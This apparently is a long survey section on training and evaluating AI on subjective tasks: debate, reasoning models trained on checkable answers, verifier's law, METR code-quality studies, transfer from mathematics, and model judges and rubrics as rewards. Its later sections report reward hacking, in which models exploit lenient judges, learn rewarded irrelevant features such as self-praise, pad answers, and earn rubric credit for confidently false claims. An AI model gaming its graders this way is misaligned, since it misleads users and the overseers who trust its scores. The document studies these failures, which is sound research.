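Another way to help judges is to divide a task into parts they can manage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes one such method, iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a harder question from answers to easier subquestions.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which this works perfectly. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The AI also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and a second AI points out which. They divide that half again and continue. After 20 steps only one number is left, and the judge settles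 the original claim by testing it.

The method works because the total is exactly the sum of its parts. Summarizing a book is somewhat similar, since a person can check each chapter's summary against the chapter, then the book's summary against the chapter summaries. Saunders and colleagues mention earlier experiments with iterated amplification on algorithmic tasks and with a related method on summarization, both kinds of task in which the judge has something definite to check.

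A novel's quality depends much more on how its parts fit together. Readers could approve of every chapter separately and still find the whole book repetitive. Splitting the evaluation into parts would help with a contradiction between two scenes, because a judge could read just those two. It would probably do little for pacing and would not resolve a disagreement between readers who want different kinds of ending.

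### Debate

Irving and colleagues' main proposal was to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements. The judge chooses a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest argument should be the best strategy, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

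They support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a check that the judge can carry out quickly. Without help, the judge can only settle questions q for which H(q) gives the answer directly. If an AI supplies a solution x, the judge can check H(q, x), which covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. In a debate with one statement each, the first AI wins if

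∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that it can make a statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all". If the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in the same limited way, and it includes finding perfect play in many board games.

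The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always applies H correctly. Recent theory still relies on human judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, cites the subjectivity of many tasks as a reason for human verification. But judges with different tastes would apply different versions of H, so even a perfect debate could lead them to different answers.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples shows how debate could still help with a question of taste. A traveller asks two AIs where to go on vacation, and one suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because the traveller is also the judge, nobody else's taste matters, and the debate only has to correct factual mistakes, such as the one about the passport. Debate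 would be much less useful for deciding which destination a model should recommend to everyone.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" (2018) used a simple program as the judge. It correctly identified a handwritten digit from six pixels of an image 59.4% of the time. When two AI systems argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates in ordinary language. They used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but their judges could not see the story. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, wrong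 half the time, and the judge asks it questions.

| How the judge answered | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story or any help | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After a debate | 88% | 76% |

After a debate, human judges were almost as accurate as people in an earlier study who could read the story and scored 89%. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The result is encouraging because, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a single model had learned to persuade raters who heard no opposing argument. However, Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments and did not train the debaters to win.

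The experiment's results are hard to apply to subjective tasks for two reasons. The judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. The researchers also kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way and called unambiguous, which excluded questions open to different interpretations.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. Debate helped less when the stronger models had no article hidden from the judges, giving judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. But when the AI could choose which side to argue, judges were less likely to reward wrong answers in debate than in consultancy.

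Later experiments have tested judges with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. They were right 70.1% of the time, while language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. People disagreed about these claims, but each had a known answer, so a wrong judgment was an error rather than a difference of opinion.

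*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gives no evidence that this was more than chance (p = 1.0). Weaker AI judges did not improve, which is a practical problem because training requires far more verdicts than people can provide.

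Developers would also need debate to keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a source of training rewards, cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervised, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

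At least one experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions with no right answer, so the researchers could not calculate the judges' accuracy. They instead measured which arguments persuaded the judges, and found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. This could be useful on factual questions if the models' beliefs were mostly true. On questions of taste, it could mean that judges tend to side with whatever the models already prefer, and that training on the judges' verdicts strengthens those preferences.

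## Training on checkable answers and the gap it left, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI called it a reasoning model, and other companies soon released their own. Developers make these models by training an ordinary language model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, so they don't need human judges, who could be misled. Progress on such problems was very fast, but how much of that progress carried over to tasks without checkable answers is still in dispute.

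### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in detail. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with RLVR. They called the result R1-Zero.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model was instructed to give its reasoning and then its final answer, each between its own markers, so that a program could find the answer and compare it with the key. For programming problems, software ran the code on a set of tests. The model received rewards for correct answers and for following the format.

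The software then gave each answer a weight, A, by comparing it with the rest of its group, as in the earlier example of adding two numbers. Leaving aside the reward for format, a single right answer in a group of 16 gets +3.9, and a single wrong one gets −3.9. Rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore have a large effect on training.

Finally, the software adjusted the model to raise the average, over all the answers, of

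min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL.

Here ρ is an answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a good answer more probable raises ρ and therefore the total. Clipping stops the total from rising further once a good answer's ρ passes 1 + ε or a bad answer's falls below 1 − ε, so a single batch has less influence on the model.

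The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in OpenAI's summarization experiments. Guo and colleagues set its weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move very far from the original model, which would be risky with a learned reward model. The researchers chose not to use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such graders in long training runs.

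The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and no human had to grade them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although the researchers had given it no examples of this. They note that the original model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions, which the training could then select.

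R1-Zero was poor at writing, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The researchers therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages. The table gives its scores after each stage. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model answers open-ended requests, using a language model to compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Stage | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
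|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitating thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| 3. Imitating a wider mix of examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little for scores on the open-ended tests. Those rose sharply only when the researchers added a reward for helpfulness, which they used for just the last 400 steps of the final stage because longer training with it risked reward hacking. Some of the increase may come from the model learning what a particular kind of judge prefers, since the reward model was trained on 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model made using the same prompt format as Arena-Hard.

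Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training should work on any task that a program can reliably check, but that scaling it up for tasks such as writing remains an open problem.

### Verifier's law and Toner's two questions

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule, which he called verifier's law. According to his *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task trainable:

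- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Software can check many solutions at the same time.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

The story about two sisters has none of the five properties if people have to grade it. A model judge would add speed, scale and a ranking, but it would not make readers agree or guarantee that its scores track quality.

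Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests takes time, but a program can then use it to check any number of solutions. For other tasks, checking a solution takes far longer than proposing one. For example, inventing a diet takes a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. He also observes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it is easy to check. The record therefore supports his claim about checkable tasks but provides little evidence about other tasks, which popular benchmarks rarely include. The law also concerns training on graded outputs, whereas chatbots and image generators improved enormously by learning to predict their data, with no good way to grade a finished reply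 or picture.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and keeps improving the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Whether the skill carries over to other problems matters a great deal for a general assistant, but not for AlphaEvolve, which needs only a good solution to the problem it is given.

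In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, asked what else developers could grade automatically and how far gains on automatically graded tasks would spread to other tasks. She thought rapid progress required a favourable answer to at least one of these questions.

Toner also separates being easy to verify from having a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that has to meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a reader can quickly check the constraints. (Passing that check doesn't make it a good poem.)

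She guessed that developers would find ways to grade a few more fields automatically, covering a small share of what people want from AI. She also guessed that the gains from training in those fields would carry over enough for a model to become excellent at many other tasks from small sets of hand-picked examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per task. Developers have since tried to extend automatic grading mainly by using model judges and rubrics as rewards. Her second guess concerns transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a model did not train on.

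### Software tasks the AI can check for itself

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, but does not take the exact figure literally because METR's test suite has few very long tasks.

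Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected a factor of four, and considers more than 100 plausible. A factor of 20 would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to six weeks of full-time work, near the bottom of his range of one month to several years. He thinks the horizon is far shorter at 90% reliability.

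Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, draws part of his evidence from his own trials. He set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality. He does not identify the projects, so outsiders can't check these figures.

In his account, easy checking helps the company train and evaluate the model, and it helps the AI test and correct its own work.

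A simple calculation shows how much this second use can matter. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can try each step up to three times, it succeeds 99% of the time. If the tests miss one mistake in five, the success rate drops to 35%. Long projects therefore depend heavily on how well the agent can grade its own work.

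Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that the AI can check by itself, tasks that only its trainers can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first two groups than between the last two. METR's tasks also have results that a developer can score, so the factor of 20 mostly compares two kinds of checkable work and doesn't measure how far AI lags on subjective tasks. A smaller figure in the same essay may come closer to measuring that. Greenblatt thinks that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap is not growing quickly.

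The two kinds of work differ in more than how easily they can be checked. A large software project often consists of many small jobs that an agent can do one after another, so a time horizon of a year needn't mean that the agent can plan a year ahead. Greenblatt mentions this divisibility and the need for new ideas as separate influences.

He finds that AI systems have poor taste and judgment in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was that the AI made somewhat bad choices or judged a result to be good when it wasn't. He sometimes made up for this by having it do the project more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

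One explanation he offers is that taste comes mainly from learning to predict text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and spreads poorly from one field to another. He thinks progress from text prediction is perhaps two or three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, taste should keep improving but fall further behind AI's other abilities. These are one careful user's impressions, and no standard measure of taste exists to test them against.

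### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Software also allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can be tested automatically and judged by an expert. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed all the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

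Four of those 15 had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems such as hard-to-read code. The staff estimated that each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

Some of these faults are objective. A program can check formatting, for example, but the hidden tests did not cover it. A better set of automatic checks would therefore close part of the gap, but a person or a model would still have to judge whether code is clear and easy to maintain.

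METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with better judges. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems. They did not know which solutions came from AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scored 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

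METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

For measuring progress, the trend matters more than the gap. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to tell whether subjective quality is falling behind.

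Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the reason for rejecting many solutions changed from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality. So expert judgments of the code became more favorable, though perhaps later than the test results improved.

### How far gains in mathematics spread

Training a model on mathematics alone can improve or worsen its performance on other tasks, depending on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this transfer by training a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8. It also raised the average on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following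 instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2. When they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, that second average fell to 29.0 or lower.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on the other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The result for reinforcement learning was 29%, but most of this comes from one test, on which the model improved from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the figure would be about 5%. All four tests have right answers, so neither figure measures improvement on subjective tasks.

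Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did test open-ended requests. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the prompts and the grader. The reward model they used was trained on human preferences. Here are some of the results, with the untrained model first.

| Training prompts | Grader | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
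|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Model that checks answers against a key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Compared with training on open-ended requests, training only on competition mathematics problems with checkable answers produced 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did.

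Language models judged both open-ended tests, which is a weakness because a reward model and a model judge may give higher scores for the same surface features, such as length. The models trained with the reward model wrote longer answers. Yin and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons with a different judge, which gave lower scores but the same order. The lead on Arena-Hard also remained after a correction for length and formatting. Yin and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers.

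### No transfer or slow transfer

These experiments show that training on checkable tasks can help with open-ended ones. The transfer may be slow, in which case developers could compensate with more training on checkable tasks. The AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau has made a rough guess at how much more they would need. He thinks that improving a model at a looser task related to olympiad mathematics, such as deciding which of two proofs is clearer, would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many training examples if the model trained on olympiad problems instead of the looser task itself.

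The guess is about closely related tasks, and judging a proof's clarity is much closer to olympiad mathematics than writing the sisters' story is. A constant ratio would only delay AI's improvement at subjective tasks, not make it 3 to 10 times slower. For example, if developers increased their training on checkable tasks tenfold every year, a ratio of ten would put the looser task one year behind. Pfau acknowledges that diminishing returns would keep the ratio from being truly constant. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

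One comparison in the data from Yin and colleagues fits Pfau's range, but another does not. Their model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval when trained on 1,000 open-ended prompts and almost the same when trained on 5,000 checkable questions from many subjects, a ratio of about five questions to one prompt. But General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 230,000 such questions, scored only 30.3. The comparison is imperfect because General-Reasoner's developers used their own settings. Still, if transfer were only slow, 46 times as many questions should have raised the score.

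A likely explanation is that a model that has only learned to predict text must first learn to answer a request clearly and completely. Practice on almost any task can teach this, so the early gains spread widely. After that, better mathematics and better advice require different skills. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. Stage 2 of R1's training began with a model that could already hold a conversation, and the open-ended scores hardly changed. Yin and colleagues gave their model, which had been trained on open-ended requests, a further round of training on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed.

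Yin and colleagues also tried the reverse order, training the model on mathematics first and then on the open-ended requests. This is a small test of Toner's guess that training on checkable tasks prepares a model to learn other things from few examples. The model scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 61.2 and 79.4 without the mathematics. So the extra round did not help the model learn more from the same requests. The effect could be different in models that are hundreds of times larger and reason at length before answering. The study did not test long reasoning.

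All-or-nothing grading can also hide slow progress. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, to reproduce the debate experiment in which a judge identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher marked them against 14 requirements. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but nearly every attempt missed at least one until GPT-5, so counting only complete successes made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Some later attempts failed narrowly, such as by leaving out a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

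The same thing could be happening with research ideas. If every model's ideas are too weak to use, a researcher who only asks whether they are usable will see no progress, even if each generation comes closer to being usable. Pass-or-fail scoring causes a similar problem in training. A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, whereas partial credit would score an attempt that meets five requirements higher than one that meets three.

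However, this was one programming task based on a published experiment, and its 14 requirements had definite answers. It shows that pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress, but not that models have been getting better at choosing experiments. To detect hidden progress in choosing experiments, graders would need to score how close a bad idea is to being good enough to use, and experts may disagree about that even more than about whether an idea is good enough.

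Outsiders also can't tell how much of the progress in commercial models comes from transfer, because companies rarely disclose what they trained on. Toner had this difficulty with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Its quality might have come from what the underlying model had learned from mathematics and code, or OpenAI might have found a way to grade web research automatically. The improvement in code quality that METR found between two Claude models may likewise have come from practice on code that had to pass tests, or Anthropic may have rewarded clean code directly.

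## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, developers who did not want to depend on gains in mathematics spreading to other tasks increasingly used language models to grade open-ended answers directly. A model judge reads a request with one or two answers and returns a score or a choice. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to be trained on human comparisons first, because the developer can describe the grading criteria in ordinary language.

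### How often judges agree with people

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But judges often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. They also tended to favour longer answers. When the researchers padded an answer by repeating its list in different words, weaker judges usually preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 rarely did. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but the evidence for this was weaker.

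Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely corrects a judge's bias toward answers in a particular position. A judge's preference for longer answers is more dangerous in training, because a model can learn to write longer answers but can't control which answer the judge reads first.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer judges with medical and scientific experts. Each judge made about 3,200 decisions in each field about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The first two columns of results give macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. The last two show how often each judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models. Each panel member was compared with the majority of the other two.

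| Judge | Medical experts | Science experts | Panel, medical | Panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

The frontier models matched the experts hardly any better than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. There may be little room left for improvement, since experts agree with one another only about this well on similar tests. The judges agreed much more closely among themselves. The two measures are not directly comparable and come from different sets of answers, but the gap suggests that judges share some opinions that experts don't.

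Cheap judges also tend to be lenient. Assuming the panel was correct, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a science criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts but wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. Developers still use such judges because training needs so many verdicts. One of the medical training runs in this study went through 12,519 questions five times with 16 answers each, or about a million answers to grade.

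### From a list of criteria to one number

A judge that gives a single mark out of ten has to decide what matters and how much. A rubric sets this in advance by listing separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, describes how to use such lists in reinforcement learning.

First, a language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes the rubric, following instructions that define four categories of criteria. "Essential" criteria cover facts or safety checks that an answer needs, "Important" ones cover reasoning and completeness, "Optional" ones cover style and extra depth, and "Pitfall" ones cover common mistakes. Each criterion gets a weight. The model being trained then writes several answers, and a judge marks which criteria each one meets.

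Finally, software turns the marks into a single reward. Gunjal and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. The version that Mahmoud and colleagues use is

R = [ Σ w·g (desirable criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (undesirable criteria) ] / Σ |w|.

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for undesirable features, and g is 1 if the judge finds the feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns the weight of every desirable feature it has and every undesirable one it lacks. Dividing by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1. Training then works as it does for arithmetic, by comparing each answer with the others in its group.

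The best version in *Rubrics as Rewards* improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with training on marks that a judge gave directly. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.39. The larger gain came on HealthBench, which resembles the training more closely. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations, and a model judge marks the answers against criteria written by physicians. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

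Rubrics can also help when a task has a right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, which a program would miss if it checked only the final answer. It also reports that training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

### A padded answer that wins

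Suppose one of the two sisters asks a chatbot how to tell the other that she wants to sell their late mother's house. A short answer suggests that she begin by asking what the house means to her sister, and that they have it valued before deciding anything. A long answer suggests opening with "We have to sell," which will probably start a quarrel. It adds eleven headed sections on valuations, solicitors and storage units, several of them repetitive. A judge marks both answers on four criteria without error.

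| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a way to open the conversation | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a valuation | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends legal advice | 3 | No | Yes |
| Repeats itself or wanders off the subject | −1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **9/12 = 0.75** | **11/12 = 0.92** |

The padded answer gains three points for mentioning a solicitor and loses only one for the padding. A developer who noticed this could raise the penalty from 1 to 4, and the short answer would then score higher, 0.80 to 0.73. But the model could then get full marks by cutting the repetition and keeping the tactless opening. The rubric has no criterion for tact, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would not penalize the opening.

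A weak judge would cause a different kind of error, which a better judge could correct without any change to the rubric. For example, if the long answer had recommended only "talking to someone you trust", the judge might have accepted that as legal advice.

### Rubrics written by models

Training needs thousands of rubrics, so models write most of them. RubricHub, a 2026 collection, contains automatically generated rubrics for medical and science questions, averaging almost 30 criteria each. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A parent would want a sentence or two, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a brief, direct statement, while others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the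 exact phrase "ligament laxity".

These criteria are easy to mark, but some have little to do with whether the answer is useful. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria from such rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being free of errors or other unwanted features. They point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The physician-written HealthBench criteria were somewhat better, with 22.5% of the weight on such faults.

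### Judges that accept too much

To separate the two kinds of error, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three frontier models provided the gold judgments. It marked the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between its marks and the training judge's came from the judging.

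Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge was rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the model's answers did not meet most of the criteria it was newly getting credit for. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way, although their answers were better overall.

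The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. They gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for statements that were on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

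Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which grading flaws a model finds first. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer medical questions, and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The gold judgment was the score without this bonus, so it too came from a model. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the gold score levelled off or fell.

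The table shows when this began and the odds ratio between the feature and good answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings and good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
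| Instructions | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model generally found a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training on quality also made the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for subjective tasks, because judges are known to overvalue features such as length and tidy structure, which often accompany good answers.

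Rewarding self-praise could make a model much worse at its task. Training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when training included a bonus for self-praise, the score instead fell to 36.1. A general test did not always reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise on the instruction task, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares open-ended answers, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that this judge also gave higher scores to the behavior the model had learned.

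### Qualities missing from the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether better judging was enough. They had the frontier panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

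| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. One would expect this from rubrics that mostly reward an answer for including things.

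A stronger judge helped a little with this problem. After training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The panel still preferred the original model in every case.

No people compared these answers, and the result depends partly on how the researchers told the panel to grade. They told it to pay special attention to false claims and to give the top mark for conciseness only to answers in which every sentence was useful. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might have minded the length less, but the false claims are harder to defend as a matter of taste.

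A rubric can also reward dishonest answers. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents do not support. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of the drug for preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that nobody can calculate the figure from them. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%" on the part about prevention, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that confidently gave this figure scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

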